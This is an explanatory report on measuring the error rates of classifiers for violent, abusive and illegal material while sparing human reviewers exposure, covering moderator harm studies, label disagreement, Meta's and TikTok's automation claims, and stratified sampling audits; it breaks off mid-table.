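# Validating AI classification of material too harmful for people to review

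## Why some material is kept from human reviewers, and how classifier errors are measured

Platforms, police forces and AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to find violent, abusive and illegal material. People used to do most of this sorting, and human review is still the usual way to check the software. A person looks at an item and records the right answer, called the reference label or, in many papers, the "ground truth". The developer then counts how often the classifier agrees with these labels.

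When a classifier flags a video as torture, the video may instead be a scene from a horror film or footage of an operation. Somebody has to watch it to find out, and if the classifier was right, that person has now watched torture. An exposure is one person's viewing of one harmful item. A single exposure might be justified to decide what happens to one video, but a developer learns almost nothing from one video about a classifier that processes millions. Checking videos this way to measure a torture detector's accuracy therefore requires people to watch a lot of torture. Validation in this setting means learning the classifier's error rates while people view little or none of the material.

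### Three reasons for not looking

The concern with graphic violence is psychological harm to the viewer. In most places an adult may lawfully watch a recording of a beating, and platforms pay moderators to do so. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift. It also mentions a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job, and a settlement by Meta in a case over psychological injury to moderators. Employers therefore limit how much of this material people view out of concern for their staff or fear of being sued.

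Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is different because possessing it is a crime in the United States and many other countries, with narrow exceptions. US federal law defines it as sexually explicit depictions of people under 18. A company or university laboratory can't freely collect it to test software. The people allowed to view it are mainly police. *Correlates of intimate relationship satisfaction among investigators of child sexual abuse material* reports more than 7,000 investigators and forensic examiners in the 61 American task forces on internet crimes against children. They view it because someone must decide which laws an image breaks and whether to prosecute, and must identify the victims and suspects, as Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*. Platform moderators see it too,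 and 34.4% of those Spence and DeMarco surveyed had come across it at work. Their job is to get it removed and reported, which doesn't entitle anyone to keep a collection.

Weapons instructions are kept from most reviewers because the knowledge itself is dangerous. An AI company may want a classifier that blocks any answer that would help somebody make a nerve agent. Reading such an answer will probably not distress a reviewer. But to tell a working recipe from plausible nonsense, the reviewer has to understand it, and anyone who understands a working recipe has learned how to make the agent. The test collection is also a target for theft. So only a few vetted specialists may review the material, and for much of nuclear weapon design they need a government clearance.

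Using more resilient reviewers solves only the problem of psychological injury. Of the 46 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's sample who saw distressing content every day, 16 scored in the healthy-to-low range for distress. Employers can look for such people when hiring, train them and give them breaks. They can also blur images, though trials of blurring have had mixed results. These measures don't change the law on CSAM or the danger of weapon instructions. A moderator who wasn't distressed by abuse material would still commit a crime by keeping a test set of it, and a chemist who reviewed weapon instructions calmly would still learn how to make the weapon.

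### The evidence of injury

Spence and DeMarco have the best-defined sample of moderators. They surveyed an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, and 160 of its roughly 200 moderators answered. On the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress that runs from 0 to 40, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. About a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The average was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier sample of 535 adults from the general population. The difference from students was smaller, as 17.2% of students in another study scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

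An earlier online survey by the same research group had found higher rates, with 34.6% of moderators in the moderate-to-severe range and 47.6% at 13 or above. Nobody knew who had received that survey, so distressed moderators may have been more likely to respond. The later study had an 80% response rate at a single known company, which mostly removes that concern, and it found lower rates. But the company's moderators also differed from the earlier group in being younger, mostly male, mostly in Asia and newer to the work.

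The figure most often repeated for police is close to the one for moderators. *CaseLinker* (Ramachandran, 2026), a paper on software for analysing case reports, cites a survey by Bourke and Craun of more than 600 American staff who investigate internet crimes against children. About 25% reported high to severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress (trauma from contact with other people's suffering), including intrusive thoughts and emotional numbness.

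Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, add clinical evidence by describing a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A single case can't show how common the disorder is among moderators, but it suggests that viewing such material can do more harm than lowering someone's mood. Woodhams and Duran (2024), in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, try to explain how this could happen to people who were never in danger themselves. They extend an established psychological model of PTSD to analysts in police forces and social media companies, whose exposure to trauma is indirect but repeated and sometimes extreme.

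Data labellers, who sort and tag material so that developers can train AI on it, may see much the same material as content moderators. The evidence about them here is testimony. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, met workers in Nairobi whom outsourcing companies had hired, some to moderate social media and some to help train AI. James Oyange, a former moderator, told her that he would pass people in the street and wonder whether they could do what he had seen in the videos. Accounts like his are believable, but they don't provide an injury rate. Any figure for harm to labellers is therefore based on data about moderators, which seems reasonable for labellers who watch the same videos but less so for those who mostly read text.

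### Whether harm grows with the amount seen

The best way to plan a test depends on how exposure harms reviewers. If every exposure does about the same damage, testers should minimise the total number of exposures. If damage occurs mainly above some daily rate, they could do much less harm by spreading the same exposures over many people.

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.49 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less frequent groups therefore differed by only about 0.2 points. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern. Scores seem to jump at daily viewing rather than rise steadily with frequency, which would favour spreading the work across more moderators.

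The moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and a person who is already distressed will probably find more content distressing. Existing distress could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of exposure.

Mitchell and colleagues surveyed 500 American investigators, examiners and others in criminal justice who view CSAM at work. They asked how many days a month respondents viewed it, how many images and videos they saw, and what the material contained. Almost none of these measures was linked to worse mental health. Violent CSAM was weakly linked to post-traumatic symptoms, and viewing many videos was weakly linked to depression and anxiety, with coefficients of about 0.1 for both. Their data include about fifty such comparisons, so two or three significant results would be expected by chance alone at the conventional 5% threshold. Investigators with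 more control over their own assignments reported less depression and anxiety, and this link was roughly twice as strong. Those who more often heard how their cases ended also reported less depression and anxiety.

The amount may still matter. Mitchell and colleagues recruited through conferences, a mailing list and training courses, so they reached people who were still in the field, many of them for over a decade. Their sample missed investigators whom the work had already driven out.

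In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), researchers at the outsourcing company TaskUs, tracked 311 of the company's moderators through a resilience training programme. Secondary traumatic stress, scored from 10 to 50, averaged 21.1 about two months into the job, 21.5 at about eight months, and 21.2 at about fourteen months among the 131 people with a reading then. None of the changes was statistically significant, though burnout rose a little and resilience fell a little.

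This is mildly reassuring, but the study's limitations make it less so. The first reading came after people had spent some weeks on the job, so the baseline includes any early jump in symptoms. The company also screens applicants for resilience. Savio and colleagues had no control group, and they don't know why 180 people lack a final reading. Those people may have left the company, started too late for a third survey or not answered. They had begun about a point and a half higher on the trauma scale than the people who remained. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if worse-affected people were more likely to drop out of the data.

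Moderators also differ in temperament before they see any harmful material. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (de Villa, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared temperament questionnaires that 336 TaskUs moderators in the Philippines had completed when they applied with their later wellbeing surveys. Those who had described themselves as prone to brooding tended to report more secondary trauma in their first months of work, though the correlation was a modest 0.23. Most of the moderators answered only two or three of ten possible surveys, which could skew the results if those who were struggling were more likely to stop answering.

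None of these studies can establish that viewing the material caused the distress, because no researcher assigned some people to see more of it than others or measured people's distress before their first day. Other strains of the job, such as time pressure and insecure contracts, could cause part of the distress. The job can also be better than a moderator's previous one. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's sample who had moved from customer support, half said that their wellbeing had improved. Savio and colleagues reasonably argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical, but this doesn't rule out comparing two programmes or two workloads.

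Roughly a quarter of the people who do this work report substantial distress, and daily viewing is associated with more distress in at least one well-defined group. We don't know how one additional exposure affects one person. These studies don't identify a safe level of exposure, so an exposure limit, meaning the number of exposures that an audit or a single reviewer may use, is for now a precaution.

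### TikTok's cuts

By late 2026, software handled most of the moderation volume on the large platforms. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of the year and says that automated detection accounted for over 97% of them (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The remainder is still about 5.6 million videos in three months. A former moderator told Elton that the material that the software missed and that reached her team included terrorism, rape and the sexual exploitation of children.

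Meanwhile, moderation teams have been shrinking. In 2025 TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk while it invested in AI moderation. The chair of a House of Commons committee complained that the company had "come up empty to show" that users would be no worse off (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). Cuts in Singapore and elsewhere followed in July 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Dublin was to lose about 300 jobs even after TikTok created 320 new ones (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026), and within weeks the company was planning another round of cuts there (The Irish Times, *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, 2026). TikTok's separate American venture laid off 250 people and said it would close its Nashville office,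 where part of its moderation team worked, on 5 October. It declined to comment on replacing the lost capacity (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much of this is AI taking over the work. TikTok did not attribute the July cuts to AI and talked about centralising its workforce. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, the journalist Dan Israel (2026) describes TikTok and Meta turning to AI in Europe and also moving some of the work elsewhere. Jobs that move to cheaper cities still require people to watch the videos.

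The 97% figure is the share of removals that began with software. It could be just as high if half of those removals were mistakes, or if the software missed most of the torture on the platform. Measuring mistaken removals and missed material requires other figures.

### How to count a classifier's errors

A yes/no classifier either flags an item or passes it, and the item is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. A harmful item that the classifier flags is a hit (true positive), and one that it passes, such as a real torture video, is a miss (false negative). A harmless item that it flags, such as a horror film mistaken for torture, is a false alarm (false positive), and one that it passes is a correct pass (true negative).

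Four ratios come out of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: (hits + misses) / all items.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: hits / (hits + misses).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: hits / (hits + false alarms).

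The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. People often confuse it with one minus precision, the share of flagged items that are harmless, because both sound like the frequency of false alarms. Nearly all material on a platform is harmless, so the denominator of the false positive rate includes nearly everything there.

Suppose users upload 10 million items, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 9,990,000 are harmless. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

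| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 hits | 9,990 false alarms | 19,490 |
| Passed | 500 misses | 9,980,010 correct passes | 9,980,510 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 9,500 / 19,490, or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the people whose uploads this classifier flags have done nothing wrong. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless item in a thousand, but there are 999 harmless items for every harmful one, so it produces about as many false flags as correct ones.

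Precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, so it can vary widely with prevalence even when r and f stay the same. For example, a classifier with a precision of about 91% at a prevalence of 1% has a precision of only about 9% at a prevalence of 0.01%. A developer who, for convenience, tests on a collection that is half torture and half harmless video will therefore report a precision that is a poor guide to the classifier's precision on the platform. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided that the harmful and harmless items in the test resemble the real ones.

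Plain accuracy, the share of all items the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the example scores 99.895%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

Developers can also trade one error for the other. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Readers therefore need at least two of these numbers, measured at the same threshold, to assess a claim that a system is good or Meta's claim that its AI beats human reviewers.

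Measuring precision and recall also places different demands on reviewers. To measure precision, they have to check flagged items, about half of which are harmful, so checking all 19,490 would expose them to harmful material 9,500 times. Recall depends on the misses, which are 500 videos among the nearly 10 million that the classifier passed. A reviewer who opened passed videos at random would watch about 20,000 on average to find each miss, which would take about 110 hours at 20 seconds per video. Almost all of those videos would be harmless, but the hours required make this method too expensive for almost anyone to use.

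The table also depends on there being a correct label for each of the 10 million items. Two careful people can watch all of a video and still disagree about which column it belongs in, because it might be staged or might show a lawful arrest that turned rough.

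## What makes a label correct, and who may supply it

A reviewer who labels a video "torture" makes several judgments. She decides whether the footage shows a real person in pain or an actor, and how a criminal statute or a platform's policy applies to it. Often she also needs facts that the file doesn't contain, such as who posted it and why. She can go wrong on any of these, and better training or a second opinion will correct only some of her errors.

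### Hard cases

When the person in a sexual photograph could be 17 or 19, a birth certificate would settle their age, but reviewers seldom have one. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which Cattaneo and others asked doctors, including paediatricians and forensic pathologists, to judge whether sexually mature women in pornography were over 18. The doctors did poorly, and no better than lay people. So when three reviewers agree that someone is 17, they have established only how old she looks.

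Police reviewers also apply a standard of proof. In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), an analyst says he had to be satisfied that a jury would be confident too. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026), a Dutch police reviewer says he wouldn't classify an image as CSAM if he suspected that the girl was underage but couldn't be certain. This standard is sensible in a criminal investigation, but it means that the label "not CSAM" can mean "not provably CSAM". When a classifier correctly flags an image of a 17-year-old that has this label, the flag counts as a false positive.

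The correct label depends on the rule being applied. British law covers indecent images of anyone under 18, including computer-generated pictures. One of the organisations that Rottier and her co-authors studied lists only severe abuse of real children under 13. An indecent photograph of a 15-year-old should therefore be labelled as prohibited when testing against British law, but as outside the list when testing against that organisation's rule.

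The correct label for war footage depends on the post, including its caption and author, as well as on the video. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely because of videos of killings that had circulated on social media. Anyone who watches such a video can tell what it shows. If the killers' supporters post it to celebrate, a platform will probably want to remove it. If a human rights group posts the same file as evidence, the platform may want to keep it up behind a warning. A test set made up only of video files therefore can't include the correct label for each post.

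In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case of missing context in an article for The New York Times. The year before, a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse wanted pictures for the doctor before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them as possible CSAM. Google closed the account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The company told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs.

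Google had people check the software's work, but their check didn't help because they had the photographs without the nurse's request. The classifier's decision counts as correct if Google's reviewers supply the reference label, and as a false alarm if the police supply it.

Missing context can also make an illegal image look harmless. Under Dutch case law, a neutral-looking picture can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series in which at least one image shows explicit abuse. Two reviewers will therefore label the same picture differently if only one of them recognises the series from a logo or the room.

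### How often trained people agree

In a 2017 study, Kloess and colleagues had five people classify images from one closed British case. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national police unit on child sexual abuse. The others were police employees who handled sensitive data but didn't classify such images in their current jobs. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them.

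Most of this agreement was on pictures that neither coder flagged as indecent images of a child. Of the images that at least one coder in a pair flagged, both flagged only 30% to 60%. For the pair that agreed least, the published percentages work out to about 106 images that both flagged, 236 that only one flagged, and 1,470 that neither did.

Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

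κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two coders in this example each flagged about one image in eight on average. If they had flagged at random at that rate, they would have agreed on roughly 78% of images. They actually agreed on 87%, which gives a kappa of 0.39. The best pair of coders had a kappa of 0.73.

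All five coders flagged 39 images and disagreed on another 73. One coder said of the borderline images that "on different days, I might have felt a bit differently", so even a single reviewer's labels may be inconsistent.

Because these coders were not specialists, Kloess and two of her co-authors repeated the exercise with five analysts who classify such images every day. The analysts agreed almost completely when sorting 99 image files into the three severity categories of British law (kappa 0.91). They agreed much less on age, with the lowest and highest estimates for the same image typically four to five years apart and in one case 14.

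Most of the children in that set were so young that an error of five years made no difference to whether the image was illegal. When someone looks 17, an error of two years can change whether the image is illegal, and the analysts themselves described apparent ages of 16 to 20 as borderline. The images also came from cases that had ended in convictions. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that analysts agree on how serious an illegal image is, but weak evidence that they agree on which images are illegal.

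Rottier and her co-authors tested that second kind of agreement under more realistic conditions. A reviewer at the Dutch National Police had already classified 2,031 images and videos as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". Two colleagues who do this work daily classified them again. On the roughly half of the items where they couldn't see anyone else's vote, they agreed with each other 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.670. Agreement was higher for videos (0.812) than for still images (0.601).

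For the other half they could look up the earlier votes, and agreement rose to 97.1%. The two halves contained different items, which may explain some of the rise. Rottier and colleagues suspect that reviewers were also copying earlier votes, and one reviewer admitted to checking others' answers when in doubt. Reviewers in a classifier test could similarly defer to the software if they can see that it flagged a video before they label it, and the classifier's measured accuracy would then be too high.

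The researchers then discussed 49 disputed items with the two reviewers. The most common disagreements were about whether an image belonged to a known series, how old the person was, and whether the pose or framing was sexual. Few of these disputes came from careless mistakes.

Dutch police treat an item as verified once three reviewers have cast the same vote, and Rottier and colleagues adopted this as their definition of ground truth. Disputed items stay in a queue for further votes. This rule is good for keeping innocent family photographs out of a database that platforms use to delete files automatically, but it is less suitable for producing test data because it filters out the hard cases. Even though reviewers could see earlier votes, at least one of the three dissented on about 8% of files. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the undisputed files and 60% of the disputed ones. Its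 overall accuracy is about 95%, but a developer who tests it only on verified files will report 98%.

### How label errors affect a classifier's score

A classifier can be more accurate than the people who label its test set, despite these figures. Some human errors are accidents. Dutch reviewers mentioned clicking the wrong button, and one said he had gone through 120,000 images the day before and had probably missed something. A classifier that learns from many people's labels can average out such accidents. It might also judge age better than any reviewer, and a test on photographs of people with documented birth dates could show this.

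Errors in the reference labels limit how precisely a classifier's accuracy can be measured. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score only 95%, because it will disagree with the wrong labels. A classifier that reproduces every labelling mistake will score 100%, although it is right only 95% of the time.

Let d be the share of items on which the classifier disagrees with the labels, and e the share of labels that are wrong. The classifier's true error rate can be anywhere from |d − e| to d + e. If d and e are both 5%, the true error rate is between zero and 10%. Labelling another million items in the same way would give a more precise estimate of d but would not narrow this range.

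Disagreement between reviewers puts a lower bound on e, because when two people give an item different labels, at least one of them is wrong. When the Dutch reviewers couldn't see other votes, they disagreed on 10.6% of items, so their average error rate was at least 5.3%. Disagreement doesn't give an upper bound, because reviewers who agree may have made the same mistake.

When harmful material is rare, even a tiny error rate among reviewers can ruin an estimate. On the platform with 10 million uploads, the classifier passes 500 harmful videos and 9,980,010 harmless ones. Suppose reviewers check all of these and catch every harmful video, but mislabel one harmless video in a thousand as harmful. They will record about 9,980 false misses in addition to the 500 real ones, so the classifier's measured recall will be about 48% when its true recall is 95%. A second reviewer could correct most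 of this error by rechecking only the videos that the first one marked as harmful, which would add about 500 exposures to harmful videos.

Extra votes are good at reducing accidental errors. If three reviewers each make independent errors on 5% of items, all three will be wrong about the same item only once in 8,000. Extra votes help much less when the photograph doesn't reveal the person's age, since all three reviewers can then make the same mistake. Each extra vote also exposes another reviewer to the material. One organisation in the Dutch study went from three votes to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. Rottier and colleagues recommend two votes for clear cases and a third when a reviewer flags an item as uncertain, which seems right for content moderation. They still want three independent votes for criminal evidence.

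### Having a few labels and having none

Police, national hotlines and vetted specialists can together label almost all of this material, so the usual problem for developers is that labels are scarce and held by others. In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers can test classifiers on real CSAM through partnerships with police, even where they are not allowed to train on it. The British government, for example, prohibits training on its national database of abuse images. Coelho and colleagues also advise against asking police to label more images for researchers, because those units are under strain.

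Even a few labels can expose errors that classifiers share. A developer with no labels can only compare classifiers with one another, and if they all mistake young-looking adults for children, they will agree and seem accurate. A few dozen photographs of adults with documented ages would reveal the error. An authorised body can also run the test itself and return only the scores to the developer.

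For some material, no verified label exists. A chemist may judge that a new route to a nerve agent looks plausible, but can be certain only by making the agent. Tests of weapons classifiers therefore rely on expert opinion about whether instructions would work, and the experts may be wrong without anyone ever finding out.

Being allowed to view material also doesn't mean knowing enough to label it. Any adult moderator is allowed to watch footage of a massacre, but telling a perpetrator's boast from a witness's report may require someone who speaks the language and follows the conflict. A platform decides what its own rules mean, so its policy staff are the right people to label violations. Courts decide what is legal, and everyone else, including policy staff, can only predict their decisions. Policy staff also have no special authority over facts such as a person's age.

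### Meta's claim that its AI outperforms reviewers

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would hand more content enforcement to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology, and moderators would benefit from being spared that work. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

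The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the work for some formats by the end of the year (The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays the same report).

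On 25 November The Guardian published criticism from Meta employees. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) quotes the statement Meta gave the newspaper in reply. Meta said that in its latest tests, its newer systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

This comparison needs a reference label from someone other than the reviewers under test. If their decisions were the reference, they would make no mistakes by definition, and the AI could at best tie. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying it. Those reviewers presumably also supplied the labels for the November figures, though the statement doesn't mention it.

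Experienced reviewers are a reasonable choice for deciding what Meta's rules mean, but Meta's experts also train the models. If a model has learned their mistakes along with their skill, the test will count those mistakes as correct. The test could also be biased against the AI. Experts and ordinary reviewers have probably had similar training, so they may make the same mistakes, and the test would then mark the AI wrong for correct answers that both groups miss. Random errors in the experts' labels are less worrying, since they would tend to make the difference between AI and humans look smaller than it is.

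The size of the claimed improvement also depends on figures that Meta left out. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the company's precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are right about 900. With 10% more violations and 13% fewer mistakes, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. That gain would be worth having on a platform of Meta's size, but it is small enough that a change in how the experts label posts could create or eliminate it.

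Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up by about half from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples, rather than to users posting more of this material. The company has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the same kind of model both removes posts and estimates how many violating posts remain, the posts it fails to recognise will be missing from both the removal count and the prevalence estimate.

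If an AI and human reviewers judge the same posts, experts can test whether the AI finds 10% more violations by checking only the posts that either side flagged. The ratio of their hits equals the ratio of their recalls, because the unknown total of violations cancels out. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many violations both sides miss. The reviewers' recall could be 50% and the AI's 55%, or 80% and 88%.

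An average can also hide large differences between kinds of content. In March, Meta reported that its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That was an early result for one type of violation, so it is consistent with the much smaller average in November. But if some categories improved that much, others may have improved very little or got worse. Meta's statement doesn't break results down by category or language. It also omits the number of posts tested, how often the experts agreed with each other, and whether they could see the AI's decision before making their own.

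Several employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account. They said the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes reversed. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, and they have reason to resent the layoffs, so their accounts can't establish an error rate. But they may well notice failures that Meta's tests miss, such as those involving a dialect or a local conflict with too few examples in the test set to affect the average, so Meta's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate.

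Appeals could help decide between them, since users can supply context that the reviewer lacked, as the father in San Francisco tried to do. This works only if someone independent of the original decision considers the appeal. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against account closures, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Meta could clear up much of this by publishing its test results for each policy and language, along with how often its experts agreed, without exposing anyone to another violent video.

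## Sampling audits: estimating errors from a small number of human views

A sampling audit estimates a classifier's errors by having people label a random sample of items. Because the sample is random, the auditor can calculate how far the estimate is likely to be from the true figure, however the classifier works. On the platform with 10 million uploads, 10,000 of them harmful, the classifier flagged 19,490 items and passed 9,980,510. To measure both precision and recall, the auditor needs a sample from each group.

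### Precision costs exposures and recall costs hours

Suppose the auditor draws 400 flagged items at random and reviewers label them. About 195 will turn out to be harmful, which puts precision at 49%. The usual 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated audits, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.49 and n = 400, the margin is about 5 percentage points. At 20 seconds per item, the reviewers need just over two hours, and the audit results in 195 exposures. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels (1,600) and results in about 780 exposures.

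Only about one in 20,000 passed items is a miss. When misses are this rare, the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many the sample contains. If reviewers find k misses, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, so estimating the number of misses to within 20% requires finding about 96. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, gives the round figure of 100 for YouTube and adds that random samples for the rarer policies usually contained no violating videos.

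Finding 96 misses by random sampling takes about 1.9 million views, or more than 10,000 hours, which is five to six years of full-time work for one person. This recall audit would take too long to be practical, but only 96 of its views would expose reviewers to harmful material, half as many as in the two-hour precision audit.

The auditor may not need to estimate the number of misses to within 20%. If the 9,500 hits are taken as known, 400 to 600 misses correspond to a recall between 94% and 96%. An error of 40% in the number of misses would still place recall between 93% and 97%, and would require finding only 24 misses in about 480,000 views. That is still too many views for most organisations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that estimating recall from purely random samples would place a disproportionate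 burden on platforms, and propose using classifiers to decide where to sample.

### Looking where the misses are likely to be

Passed items that the classifier scored just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than the rest. Suppose that 400 of the 500 misses are among the 9,980 highest-scoring passed items, the top 0.1%. One in 25 of these items is then harmful, so reviewers would find 96 misses in about 2,400 views, which would take 13 hours.

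This also makes the audit much less sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers mislabel one harmless item in a thousand as harmful, 2,400 views will produce two or three false misses alongside the 96 real ones, while 1.9 million random views would produce about 1,900 false misses.

To turn such a sample into an estimate for the whole platform, the auditor divides the items into score bands, called strata, estimates the harmful share in each, and weights each share by the size of its stratum. Alternatively, the auditor can give every item its own known probability of being sampled and count each sampled item as one divided by that probability, so an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand items. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because a bad score affects only an item's chance of being reviewed, not its label.

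Liu's rule for YouTube is to sample videos at each score in proportion to the square root of the share that is harmful. If 4% of videos in one score band are harmful and 1% in another, reviewers would see videos from the first band at twice the rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. In three policy areas, weighting the sample by risk score as well as by views yielded 6 to 11 times as many violating items for the same number of labels.

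An audit can rely too much on the scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval nearly three times wider than weighting by the score did. With the fourth power, the sample contained very few low-scoring items, and each represented so many others that a single label could shift the overall estimate.

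### Misses with low scores

Outside the top band, 9,970,530 passed items remain, including 100 misses. If reviewers look at 30,000 of these items at random, which takes about 170 hours, they will find nothing harmful about three times in four.

If a share p of the items is harmful, the chance of seeing none in n views is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers view 30,000 items and find nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as one in 10,000, or about 1,000 misses among 9.97 million items. Recall could then be as low as 87%, although the classifier's true recall is 95%. Lowering the upper limit to 100 misses would take about 300,000 views with no harmful items found, but there really are 100 misses, so reviewers would probably find a few.

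These low-scoring misses matter out of proportion to their number because they include whatever the classifier never learned to recognise, such as a new style of abuse video or threats in a language missing from its training data. An auditor who samples only near the threshold will not find them. Liu warns that a sampling rule based on past results can create the same gap by accident. If past samples from a low-scoring band contained no violations, the rule sets the harmful share there to zero and stops sampling the band. His remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the scores.

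Even this precaution can fail when the labeling budget is small. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of letting a model choose which items people label. One of its eight datasets held 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, making fraud about as rare as harmful uploads are in the example. The three model-guided methods all spread half of their sampling probability evenly over the data. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling.

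Wu and colleagues suspect that coverage was low because of frauds the model confidently missed. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided samples often contained none of those 39. Without them, the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow, because the sample contains no evidence that such cases exist. On the other datasets, where positive cases were less rare, coverage was close to 95%. A recall audit should therefore keep the random part of the sample large and report the rule-of-three limit for any band where reviewers found no positive cases.

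### Counting exposures as a cost

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a sample among strata when some items cost more to label than others:

n_h ∝ W_h × σ_h / √c_h

Here n_h is the number of items to draw from stratum h, W_h is the stratum's share of all items, σ_h is the standard deviation of its labels, and c_h is the cost of labelling one item. For yes/no labels, σ_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of the stratum's items that are harmful. σ_h is therefore largest when half the items are harmful. Neyman published the version with equal costs in 1934, and platforms mostly use something like it. But if the concern is reviewers' exposure to harmful material, c_h is the average number of exposures per view, which equals p_h and is therefore high in a stratum where 90% of items are harmful.

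Suppose the 19,490 flagged items fall into two bands. The 9,000 with the highest scores are 90% harmful and the other 10,490 are about 13% harmful, which gives the same total of 9,500 true positives. Each of the three samples below estimates precision to within 5 percentage points.

| How the auditor draws the flagged items | Views | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
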